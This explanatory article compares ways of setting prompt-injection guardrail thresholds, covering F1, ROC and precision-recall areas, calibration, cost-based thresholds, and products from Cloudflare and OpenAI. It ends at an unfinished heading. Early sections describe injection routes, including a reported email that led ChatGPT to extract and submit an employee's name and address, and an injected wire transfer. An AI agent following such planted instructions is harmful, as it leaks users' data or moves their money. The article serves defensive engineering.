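# Tuning prompt-injection guardrails: choosing a blocking threshold first or a continuous risk score first, and the effect on false blocks

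## How a guardrail turns a risk score into a block

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text intended to make a large language model follow an attacker's instructions. A prompt-injection guardrail is software, separate from an application's main model, that checks the text or actions passing through the application and blocks those that look like part of such an attack. It typically computes a risk score, which is higher for more suspicious text or actions, and blocks anything that scores at or above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

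Developers use test data to choose a guardrail's settings. They can pick the settings that give the best blocking decisions, or pick the settings that give the best risk score and then set thresholds on that score. This choice can affect how often the guardrail blocks people who have done nothing wrong.

### How an injection reaches an agent

An agent is a language model connected to software tools. Suppose a user asks it to add a flight time to a calendar. The model proposes a tool call, such as a search of the user's inbox. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the result to the model's prompt, and the model proposes the next call. This repeats until the task is finished. By then, the prompt contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results in one continuous text.

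The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, points out that current language models don't enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, so a sentence in a retrieved document can steer the model much as a sentence from the developer would. Attackers exploit this, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes two routes. In direct injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the chat or input field. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in a web page, document, email or support ticket that the model has to read, and the victim is the user, who may never see the text.

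A prompt injection can look like ordinary text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers reported to the company. The email reads like a routine follow-up on restructuring papers, with a list of action items. Among them is a passage claiming that the recipient's "assistant tool" has full authorization to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT for deep research on the day's emails.

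A guardrail can intervene at the user's input, at the result a tool returns, or at the tool call the agent proposes. A check on the user's input would have missed this email because the user's request was innocent. A check on the tool result would have examined the email, but OpenAI warns that systems that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary usually fail to catch fully developed attacks of this kind, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A check on the proposed call can compare what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for.

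### Two products and their scales

Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure between websites and their visitors, places its guardrail in front of the application. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), the guardrail runs each incoming prompt through several detection modules and attaches the results to the request, where the customer's firewall rules can use them. When the guardrail cannot find the prompt inside a request, it examines the entire request body, which Cloudflare acknowledges can produce false positives.

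Cloudflare's injection score runs from 1 to 99, and a low number means a likely attack. *Prompt injection detection* labels 1–19 as high likelihood, 20–49 as moderate and 50–99 as low. The score blocks nothing until the customer writes a rule. One of the company's example rules blocks every prompt that scores below 20. Another presents a challenge to prompts below 40, which adds friction without refusing them. If a customer applies both, with the blocking rule first, a prompt scoring 12 is blocked, one scoring 33 meets a challenge, and one scoring 70 passes.

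OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guardrail in which a second language model compares each proposed tool call, and each result, with the user's goal. In the documentation's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent proposes a weather lookup and a wire transfer of 1,000 to an unknown recipient. The transfer triggers the guardrail. The checking model returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the action doesn't match the request, and the developer sets a `confidence_threshold`, 0.7 in the example, as the minimum that triggers a flag.

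A separate setting controls what happens after a flag. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the agent version of the library rejects the flagged call or result by default, then lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A developer can choose to halt the run instead.

Both products turn text or a proposed action into a score, compare the score with a threshold, and use a rule to assign an action to each side of the threshold. Their scores run in opposite directions, which is easy to get wrong when adjusting the threshold. To flag fewer legitimate prompts, a Cloudflare customer should lower the threshold, while an OpenAI developer should raise it. Research on these guardrails mostly uses OpenAI's direction, in which a higher score means more risk.

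Whatever the threshold, both products also let unscored cases through unless the developer takes precautions. Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* is set to 100 for requests that Cloudflare did not score, so a rule that blocks scores below 20 never matches them. OpenAI's library by default treats a check that fails to run as one that found nothing, but it has a strict mode that raises an error instead.

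Neither scale shows where a developer should set the threshold. Cloudflare advises customers to start with a rule that logs prompts scoring below 40 without blocking them, and then to review the log. Under this advice, customers lower the threshold to perhaps 25 if the rule caught legitimate prompts, or raise it to perhaps 50 if attacks are getting through, before they switch the rule to blocking. This is sensible, but the log contains only prompts that scored below 40, so customers can use it to find false alarms but must find missed attacks some other way.

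### Measuring the decisions

An invented example illustrates the usual measures. A guardrail has scored ten tool calls, and people have labelled eight of them legitimate and two malicious. The legitimate calls score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. The malicious calls score 0.60 and 0.90.

Malicious recall is the share of malicious cases that the guardrail catches. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate cases that it blocks. This is a false-positive rate that excludes legitimate calls held only for confirmation. Each threshold has an operating point, which consists of these two rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail blocks both malicious calls and two of the eight legitimate ones. At 0.8, it misses one of the two malicious calls and blocks no legitimate ones.

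Precision is the share of blocked cases that really are malicious. The F1 score combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted equally. The two classes here are malicious calls and legitimate calls.

| Threshold | Malicious recall | False-block rate | Precision | F1, malicious class | Macro-F1 |
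|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/2 | 2/8 | 2/4 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 2/2 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 | 0/8 | 1/1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The malicious-class F1 is the same at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, although the results are very different. At 0.5 the guardrail catches every attack but interrupts two users, while at 0.8 it interrupts nobody but misses half the attacks. Macro-F1 is higher at 0.8 than at 0.5, and higher still at 0.6. Neither formula accounts for how much harm a false block or a missed attack does, so a developer who maximises macro-F1 accepts a particular trade-off between the two errors, perhaps without noticing.

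Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is malicious. The benchmark in OpenAI's documentation contains 1,486 malicious cases and 97 legitimate ones, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have 94% precision on it.

A second threshold can ease the tradeoff between missed attacks and false blocks. For example, a guardrail could block calls that score 0.8 or higher and escalate those from 0.6 up to 0.8, holding them for confirmation or review. It would then block the malicious call at 0.90 and send a reviewer two calls, one malicious (0.60) and one legitimate (0.70). The false-block rate would stay at zero, but that rate doesn't include the reviewer's time or the user's wait.

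### Measuring the score

All of these numbers change when the threshold moves, whereas other measures describe the score itself. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counted as half. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs, and the guardrail orders all of them correctly except the malicious call at 0.60 and the legitimate one at 0.70. The area is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, regardless of where the developer sets the threshold.

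The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall in the same way. A common way to compute the area under it is to go down the list from the highest score, take the precision at each malicious call, and average the results. Here precision is 1/1 at the call scored 0.90 and 2/3 at the one scored 0.60, which gives an area of 0.83. The legitimate calls at the bottom of the list don't affect this figure, but they supply most of the easy pairs behind the ROC figure. The precision-recall area is therefore the more demanding measure when attacks are rare.

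The area under an ROC curve covers every false-positive rate, including those at which nobody would run a guardrail, so a model can have a high area and still miss attacks at a usable threshold. In OpenAI's own results, the default checking model has an area of 0.9865 but a recall of 0.0000 at a false-positive rate of 1%. An earlier edition of the same documentation used a different benchmark of 1,000 synthetic traces, half of them malicious, and reported an area of 0.9930 for that model, with a recall of 0.986 at the same false-positive rate.

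The zero may be misleading, however, because the test included only 97 legitimate cases. A single wrong flag would exceed the 1% limit, so the limit permits none. The newer results also give a precision of 0.9986 at 95% recall, which implies two wrong flags, or a false-positive rate of about 2%. The model's apparent collapse is therefore due to two legitimate traces with very high scores. Measuring how a guardrail behaves at a 1% limit requires far more than 97 legitimate cases.

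The area under the ROC curve can be a poor guide to how many attacks a detector catches at a low false-positive rate, and small samples are not the only reason. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested a range of detectors in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, using a set that included 384 legitimate prompts. One of their hybrid models had an average ROC area of 0.78 but caught no adversarial prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

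Neither kind of area reveals whether a score of 0.7 means anything like a 70% chance of an attack. That property is calibration: among cases that score around 0.3, about 30% should turn out to be malicious. Expected calibration error measures the departure from it. The evaluator sorts the cases into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of malicious cases, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

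ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |malicious share in bin − average score in bin|

With two bins divided at 0.5, the six lower calls in the example average 0.20 and none is malicious, while the four upper ones average 0.69 and half are malicious. The error comes to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.19, or roughly 0.2. (Ten cases are far too few for a serious estimate.)

Calibration can change while ranking stays the same. If the developer squares every score, the order of the ten calls doesn't change, and neither do the two areas, but the calibration error, with the same two bins, falls to about 0.07. The legitimate call at 0.70 now scores 0.49 and the malicious one at 0.60 now scores 0.36, so a threshold of 0.5 that used to block four calls blocks only one. Because a threshold applies only to the scores it was set for, a developer who changes the scoring model or rescales its output has to set the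 threshold again.

### What the developer optimises first

Akinrele and Gowda treat these two groups of measures as two views of the same detector. The ranking view measures whether attacks score higher than legitimate prompts, while the deployment view measures the quality of allow-or-block decisions within a limit on false positives. Their detectors sometimes ranked differently under the two views, so it matters which view guides the choice of settings.

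*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names two approaches, threshold-first and continuous-risk-first selection. In threshold-first selection, the developer judges each candidate configuration, including its thresholds, by the decisions it produces on test data. Choosing by macro-F1 on the ten calls above gives a threshold of 0.6 and one false block in eight. In continuous-risk-first selection, the developer first compares candidate scores by how well they rank calls by risk and how well calibrated they are, then sets thresholds on the best score. The developer might set the blocking threshold at 0.8 if the application cannot tolerate false blocks, and might add a band for review below it.

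Both approaches end with a threshold, because a proposed tool call must run, wait or stop. They differ in what the developer optimises before setting it.

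## The case for tuning the blocking decision first

The argument for choosing the threshold first starts from the fact that users and attackers experience only whether each proposed call runs, waits or stops. If two guardrails make the same decision on every call, differences in their underlying scores don't affect either group.

The rates that matter are therefore the ones at the threshold in use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, treats low false-positive rates as the relevant region, because a guardrail that screens every tool output sees far more legitimate outputs than injected ones. The area under the ROC curve also covers higher false-positive rates. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreak detectors can have a high area but low recall on particular families of jailbreaks, which are prompts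 meant to get a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse.

ROC area can mislead a developer who is choosing between two scores. In an invented example with 100 legitimate calls and 10 malicious ones, score A ranks all ten attacks just below the five highest-scoring legitimate calls, which gives an ROC area of 0.95. Score B ranks seven attacks above every legitimate call and the other three in the middle of the legitimate ones, for an area of 0.85. Score A looks better by this measure, but if the developer can accept only one false block per 100 legitimate calls, score A catches no attacks and score B catches seven.

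The ranking can also stay good while the decisions get much worse. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into windows and flags the whole document if any window scores above the threshold. If each legitimate window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of at least one. In the paper's tests, the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5 kept rising as documents grew longer, but the ROC area stayed high, so a developer who tracked only the area would have missed the problem.

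Threshold-first selection can still produce an excellent risk score, but good ranking at thresholds nobody will use does not count toward the selection.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

To compare decisions, a developer has to say what makes one set of decisions better than another. The most direct answer is expected cost, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule. Let p be the calibrated probability that a call is malicious, C_block the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a missed attack, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the call has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is at least as cheap when

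(1 − p) × C_block ≤ p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The guardrail should block a call that has a 98% chance of being legitimate. Elkan makes a similar point about banks, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine. If a false block is four times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Only the ratio matters, so the developer doesn't need to put a monetary value on either error.

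The ratio can differ from one call to the next. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a genuine one, loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one, and earns 2% by approving a genuine one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $10 payment only at about 40%. By the same logic, an agent's wire transfers should have a lower threshold than its calendar entries.

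The formula requires calibrated probabilities, but threshold-first selection doesn't. A developer can try each threshold on labelled data, add up the weighted errors and keep the threshold with the lowest total. For the ten calls in the previous section, if a miss has a weight of 99 and a false block has a weight of 1, thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 give totals of 2, 1 and 99. If a false block has a weight of 4 and a miss has a weight of 1, the totals are 8, 4 and 1, so the best of the three moves from 0.6 to 0.8. Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The chosen threshold still depends on the mix of attacks and legitimate calls in the labelled data.

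### What the common objectives prefer

Developers can also select a threshold by a standard objective, such as accuracy or F1, without stating how they weigh misses against false blocks, but the objective still implies a weighting. In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues prove that for a large family of objectives, the best classifier applies a threshold to the true probability, and the objective determines that threshold. Under the cost rule above, a threshold of t treats a miss as (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false block, so developers can calculate the weighting from the threshold.

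| Objective | Best achievable value | Best threshold on a calibrated probability | Implied cost of a miss, if a false block costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | any | 0.50 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 |
| F-beta, β = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| F-beta, β = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.1 |

The F1 rows follow from a result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014). If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. F1 is twice the number of caught attacks divided by the number of attacks plus the number of blocks. Blocking one more call, with probability p of being malicious, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1.

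For uncalibrated scores, the theorem is more general. The guardrail should block a call with score s when

b × P(s | malicious) / ((1 − b) × P(s | legitimate)) ≥ J

where b is the base rate and J is the number of caught attacks divided by the sum of caught attacks, misses and false blocks, at the best threshold. A cost rule has a constant in place of J. Under F1, then, the decision on one call depends on the rest of the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% probability. The F1-optimal rule flags it if it has the highest probability in its batch, but not if all the others have a probability of 50%, when the threshold is about one third.

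This means that the worse a guardrail's score separates attacks from legitimate calls, the lower its best F1 and the lower the threshold that achieves it. Lipton and colleagues show that if the score contains no information, blocking every call maximises expected F1.

Macro-F1 protects against that extreme, because blocking everything reduces the F1 of the legitimate class to zero. But it still implicitly weights missed attacks against false blocks. Suppose a guardrail sees 1,000 calls, of which 50 are malicious, and it catches 40 attacks but also blocks 40 legitimate calls. The same marginal calculation, applied to both classes, shows that macro-F1 rises if the guardrail also blocks a call whose probability of being malicious is above about 0.32. At that threshold, a missed attack counts roughly twice as much as a false block. The malicious class dominates because it is small, so an extra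 catch changes its F1 much more than an extra false block changes the F1 of the 950 legitimate calls.

F-beta lets the developer tilt the balance. It combines precision and recall as

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

and a β below 1 favours precision. Koyejo and colleagues give its best threshold as the best achievable F-beta divided by 1 + β². As the table shows, a fixed β doesn't fix the price. With β = 0.2, a strong detector treats a false block as more than ten times as costly as a miss, but a weak one treats them as about equal.

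The Neyman-Pearson approach replaces the price with a limit: maximise malicious recall while keeping the false-block rate at or below a chosen level α. Tehabsim and colleagues write the threshold as the 1 − α quantile of the scores of legitimate cases. With 1,000 legitimate scores and a 1% limit, the developer sets the threshold so that no more than ten of them fall above it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does this for three released injection detectors. Placing the threshold requires no examples of attacks, though choosing between two scores does. (Whether the limit holds beyond the sample is a separate statistical question.)

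This objective also reflects a preference, because it doesn't penalize false blocks below the limit. Under a 1% limit, it ranks a configuration with 81% recall and a 0.9% false-block rate above one with 80% recall and a 0.1% rate, though many developers would rather have the second.

### A precision-weighted objective in practice

In *AlignTree*, Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) detected jailbreaks from a language model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt. A random forest (a classifier that combines many small decision trees) turns these activations into a harmfulness score. For each of nine models, they chose the score threshold that maximised F-beta on validation data, with β = 0.2 to avoid excessive refusals.

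They then checked the selected threshold by testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measuring attack success and refusals. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the selected threshold did better than all the others. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report a selected threshold of 0.59 and a best value of 0.6, but in the main text they give the selected threshold as 0.88 and don't explain the difference.

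The results fit the preference for precision. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the detector refused no prompts in four sets of harmless questions and reduced the success rate of one set of malware requests from 91% to 4%. But it reduced the success rate of PromptInject, a set of instruction-override attacks, only from 50% to 41%. A competing defence, in which the model judges its own responses, reduced PromptInject's success rate to 16% but refused between 37% and 72% of the harmless questions.

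This is decent evidence that an F-beta threshold can work well, but weak evidence for the threshold-first approach as a whole, because Goren and colleagues didn't compare their rule with selecting the detector by ranking or calibration. In addition, their harmless prompts were commonsense and science questions, which are much easier to tell apart from attacks than, say, a legitimate email that asks an agent to forward a document.

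### False blocks nobody agreed to

The main objection to choosing the threshold first is that objectives like macro-F1 hide a trade-off between false blocks and missed attacks. In the example of 1,000 calls, that trade-off would be the same for a payments agent and a calendar assistant, given the same scores and labels. A developer can therefore raise recall by adding false blocks that nobody agreed to, as Zhang and colleagues found when they selected by thresholded decisions in *STARS*. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tuned detectors' thresholds by F1 on validation data, warns that most of the detectors' alarms would be false at the attack rates of real traffic.

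Lipton and colleagues found a case of this outside security. They trained a system to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 possible labels and set the thresholds to maximise F1 averaged over all the labels. The system then assigned several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. It had almost no information about those labels, so the objective favoured applying them widely. A guardrail's macro-F1 covers far fewer classes and is less exposed to this problem.

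Choosing a threshold by F1 is also sensitive to chance. Lipton and colleagues simulated scores unrelated to the labels, using a million samples per run. With such scores, flagging everything is always optimal in theory. But when positive cases were rare, the threshold with the highest F1 on the sample usually flagged only a small fraction of cases.

A developer can answer this objection by weighting false blocks against missed attacks or by limiting the false-block rate. Both methods are still threshold-first, because the developer still judges each configuration by its decisions. In the example above, the 40 false blocks among 950 legitimate calls are a rate of 4.2%. A 1% limit would permit only nine, so it would rule that configuration out however good its macro-F1. If the developer instead weights a false block ten times as heavily as a miss, the 40 false blocks count as much as 400 misses,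 whereas letting every attack through would be only 50 misses.

This reply answers the objection to macro-F1, but somebody still has to decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false block, and the harm from a missed attack is hard to estimate. If one person thinks a miss is 99 times as bad and another thinks it is 999 times as bad, their thresholds will differ by a factor of ten. A limit on false blocks is easier to agree on, since a support team can estimate how many interruptions it can handle, but it leaves the harm from missed attacks unstated.

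Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, given this kind of uncertainty, evaluation should reward good probability forecasts across thresholds and base rates. As a compromise, they also offer a version of the Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome) that covers only a chosen range of thresholds. A developer who believes that a miss is between 20 and 200 times as bad as a false block could compare scores only over thresholds from about 0.005 to 0.05.

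The width of that range matters because the better score depends on the false-block limit. Score B was the clear choice when the limit was one false block in 100. If the limit later rises to five, Score A catches all ten attacks and Score B still catches seven, so a developer who kept only Score B would now have the worse configuration.

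## The case for tuning the risk score first

Developers who tune the risk score first hope to build a single score that works well across many false-block limits, so they don't have to commit to one.

Their argument begins with the harm from each kind of error, which differs between deployments. Under the cost rule in the previous section, an operator who considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a false block needs a threshold of 0.01, while one who considers it four times as bad needs 0.2. The harm can also change over time, for example when a company gives its calendar assistant access to payments. Content moderation standards vary too. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that X permits properly labelled adult content while some Reddit communities restrict it.

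A single calibrated score can serve all these deployments, because each operator can work out a threshold from how bad a missed attack would be compared with a false block. This especially helps operators that have no labelled attacks and so can't search for a good threshold on their own data. A score that ranks calls well but is poorly calibrated can also serve several deployments, but each operator then needs labelled cases to find its threshold.

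A binary verdict is much less flexible than a continuous score. If a guardrail labels two calls "malicious" without showing that one scored 0.55 and the other 0.99, a reviewer who has time to examine only one can't tell which to choose, and an operator who gets complaints can't raise the threshold. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) notes that when a language model acts as the guardrail and provides no score threshold, developers can only adjust its system prompt.

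Zhang and colleagues argue in *STARS* that developers should train and select the score, then add thresholds. That recommendation doesn't quite follow from the problem with binary verdicts, because a guardrail selected by setting the threshold first usually has a score too, though that score wasn't chosen to work well at other thresholds.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probability. One example is the squared gap that the Brier score averages, with the outcome counted as 1 for a malicious call and 0 for a legitimate one. Suppose 30% of calls of a certain kind are malicious. If a guardrail gives them all a score of p, the average penalty is

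0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

The average squared gap is 0.30 at p = 0, 0.25 at p = 0.5, and lowest at p = 0.3, where it is 0.21. The absolute gap is not a proper scoring rule. Its average, 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p, is lowest at p = 0, so a developer who trained on it would push the score of these calls towards zero.

Log loss is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the guardrail gave to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the score of a real attack falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises from 0.96 to 1.00, while the log loss rises from 3.9 to 6.9. With a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail would block the attack at the higher score and miss it at the lower one.

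The Brier score is also directly related to costs. Let c be the threshold that an operator's costs imply, with those costs scaled so that a false block costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. An attack with score s gets through whenever c is above s, so its average cost over all c from 0 to 1 is (1 − s)² / 2. The operator blocks a legitimate call with score s whenever c is at or below s, so its average cost is s² / 2. Both are half the Brier penalty. *Technical Note* (2011) shows more generally that if operators set thresholds to match their costs, and every c is equally likely, the expected loss is the Brier score, apart from the scaling of the costs.

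Assuming that every c is equally likely is unrealistic for security, since half of that range covers operators who consider a false block worse than a missed attack. Flores and colleagues' restricted Brier score addresses this problem. The result also depends on operators moving their thresholds. Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, shows that if the threshold stays fixed while costs vary, the expected loss corresponds to the ordinary error rate instead. A developer who expects to use only one threshold therefore has less reason to optimise the Brier score.

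Guardrails can be trained on probabilities instead of 0-or-1 labels. *ProbGuard* (2026) samples continuations of a language model's unfinished response to estimate the probability that the response will become unsafe, then trains the guardrail to predict that estimate.

### Reliability bands and temperature scaling

Expected calibration error reduces calibration to one number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a reliability diagram covers the whole range of scores. For each band of scores, the diagram plots the share of inputs that are malicious against the average score.

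Neural networks are often overconfident, with scores too close to 0 or 1. Temperature scaling is a simple correction, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was often the most effective one. For a guardrail with two labels, the developer converts each score s to log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), and replaces s with

1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer usually chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled data. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

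Here is an invented test set of 1,000 calls from an overconfident guardrail:

| Raw score | Calls | Malicious calls | Share malicious | Score after scaling, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 45 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Real data rarely fit this neatly. Suppose the operator considers a false block four times as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of 0.8. With the raw scores, the guardrail blocks the top two bands, including 59 legitimate calls. With the scaled scores, it blocks only the top band, including 9 legitimate calls. It also misses another 150 attacks, but the weighted error total, counting each false block as four misses, falls from 331 to 281.

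The operator could have found the same policy by trying different thresholds on the labelled calls. But with a calibrated score, the next operator doesn't have to repeat the search, even if they weigh false blocks and missed attacks differently.

### Good ranking without calibration, and the reverse

Temperature scaling changes calibration but not ranking, as squaring the scores did in the earlier ten-call example, so a guardrail can rank calls well and still be poorly calibrated. A guardrail that gave every call a score of 0.336 would be perfectly calibrated, since 336 of the 1,000 calls are malicious, but useless for telling attacks from legitimate calls.

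The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and how well the scores separate malicious from legitimate calls. It is 0.137 for the raw scores, 0.124 for the scaled scores and 0.223 for the constant score. Miscalibration accounts for 0.013 of the raw scores' 0.137, and the other 0.124 comes from each band mixing malicious and legitimate calls.

Good classification doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine models that detect harmful content. They calculated each model's confidence from the relative probabilities of its label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". On jailbreak prompts, the WildGuard model had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. On ordinary benchmarks, all nine models had average calibration errors of at least 10%.

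Temperature scaling helped most models only slightly. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The average calibration error on model responses fell for eight of the nine models, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for the other, MD-Judge. These are older models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a correction fitted on one dataset will carry over to another.

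Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) got better results in *NEXUS* with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a constant and also shifts them by a constant. They used it in a guardrail that checks an agent's planned tool calls. On 128 synthetic plans, the calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.013 and the Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041. However, the training and test plans came from the same templates, which makes calibration easier.

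### FlexGuard and changing standards

FlexGuard tests whether one score can serve several policies, though for moderating harmful content rather than detecting prompt injection. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, with five severity tiers from benign to extreme. Their strict policy allows only benign items, the moderate policy also allows low-severity items, and the loose policy allows moderate-severity items too.

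FlexGuard gives each item a score from 0 to 100. Ding and colleagues created its training targets by having a larger language model rate items with a rubric that assigns each severity tier a 20-point range. They then rescaled the ratings to match the items' existing labels, placing safe items between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 40 and 100. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the ratings and explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward the correct harm category and a score close to the target.

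The score is described as calibrated, but it measures severity. A score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the item is harmful, so an operator can't compare it with a threshold from the cost formula.

Ding and colleagues chose thresholds in two ways. One was to use the rubric's thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the strict, moderate and loose policies, with 40 as the default. The other was to try thresholds from 0 to 100 and keep the one with the highest F1 on a 400-item validation set. They converted the "safe" or "unsafe" answers of two rival guards, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, into probabilities and fitted a threshold for each policy. For GPT-5, they included the policy's rubric in the prompt.

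| F1 (%) | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, fitted thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, fitted thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard, fitted thresholds | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
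| GPT-5, rubric in prompt | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |

FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard score almost the same on prompts under the strict policy, but FlexGuard is 11 points ahead under the loose one. On public benchmarks, where each item has one fixed label, FlexGuard is less than a point behind its best rival on prompts and less than a point ahead on responses. These results support tuning the score first where standards vary, and suggest that doing so matters much less where standards are fixed.

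The training method also matters. A version that Ding and colleagues trained on binary labels alone had an average F1 of 64.3% on prompts. Training on continuous targets drawn at random around the same labels gave 64.6%, so a continuous output barely helped without information about severity. A version trained on the rescaled rubric ratings reached 77.9%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 81.8%.

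The comparison with binary guards has a flaw, however. WildGuard's F1 scores on responses, 66.7% under the strict policy and 54.5% under the moderate policy, are exactly what a guard would get by flagging every response. With its built-in decision rule, WildGuard scored 77.5% under the moderate policy, so something probably went wrong when Ding and colleagues fitted its threshold. Qwen3Guard also averaged higher on responses with its built-in loose setting (77.8%) than after fitting (76.6%). FlexGuard's average of 80.3% is still higher, but its real advantage over binary guards is smaller than it appears in the main results. Because Ding and colleagues report only F1, their results don't show how often each guard blocked harmless content.

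### Scores that are continuous only in name

A score may have a continuous scale but take only a few values. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a guardrail that scores how easily an agent could reverse a planned action. A higher score means a safer plan, and the guardrail rejects plans below 0.80. The 979 admitted plans that they examined had only four different scores:

| Reversibility score | Plans |
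|---|---|
| 1.000 | 372 |
| 0.990 | 291 |
| 0.855 | 211 |
| 0.810 | 105 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 would reject none of these plans. Raising it to 0.82 would reject 105, and raising it past 0.855 would reject another 211, with no change in between. The scores cluster because people assigned a fixed weight to each type of action, and a plan takes the score of its least reversible step.

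An injection guardrail with this problem might be unable to meet an operator's limit on false blocks. If the highest-scoring 5% of legitimate calls all have the same score, the operator can block all of them or none of them, but can't choose a false-block rate of 1%. Calibration doesn't help, because the invented guardrail above had four possible scores both before and after temperature scaling. Developers can detect the problem by counting the distinct scores of legitimate calls near the thresholds they might use.

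Even a finely graded score may have little influence on the final decision. NEXUS combines its risk score with fixed safety rules, and Hossain and colleagues found that changing the score's thresholds didn't affect how many unsafe plans the system caught or how many safe plans it interrupted. The rules alone had already flagged the unsafe plans the system caught. Adding the score to the rules did help the system choose whether to allow, block, confirm or revise a plan, raising accuracy on that choice from 37% to 64%.

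### Postponing the decision about false blocks

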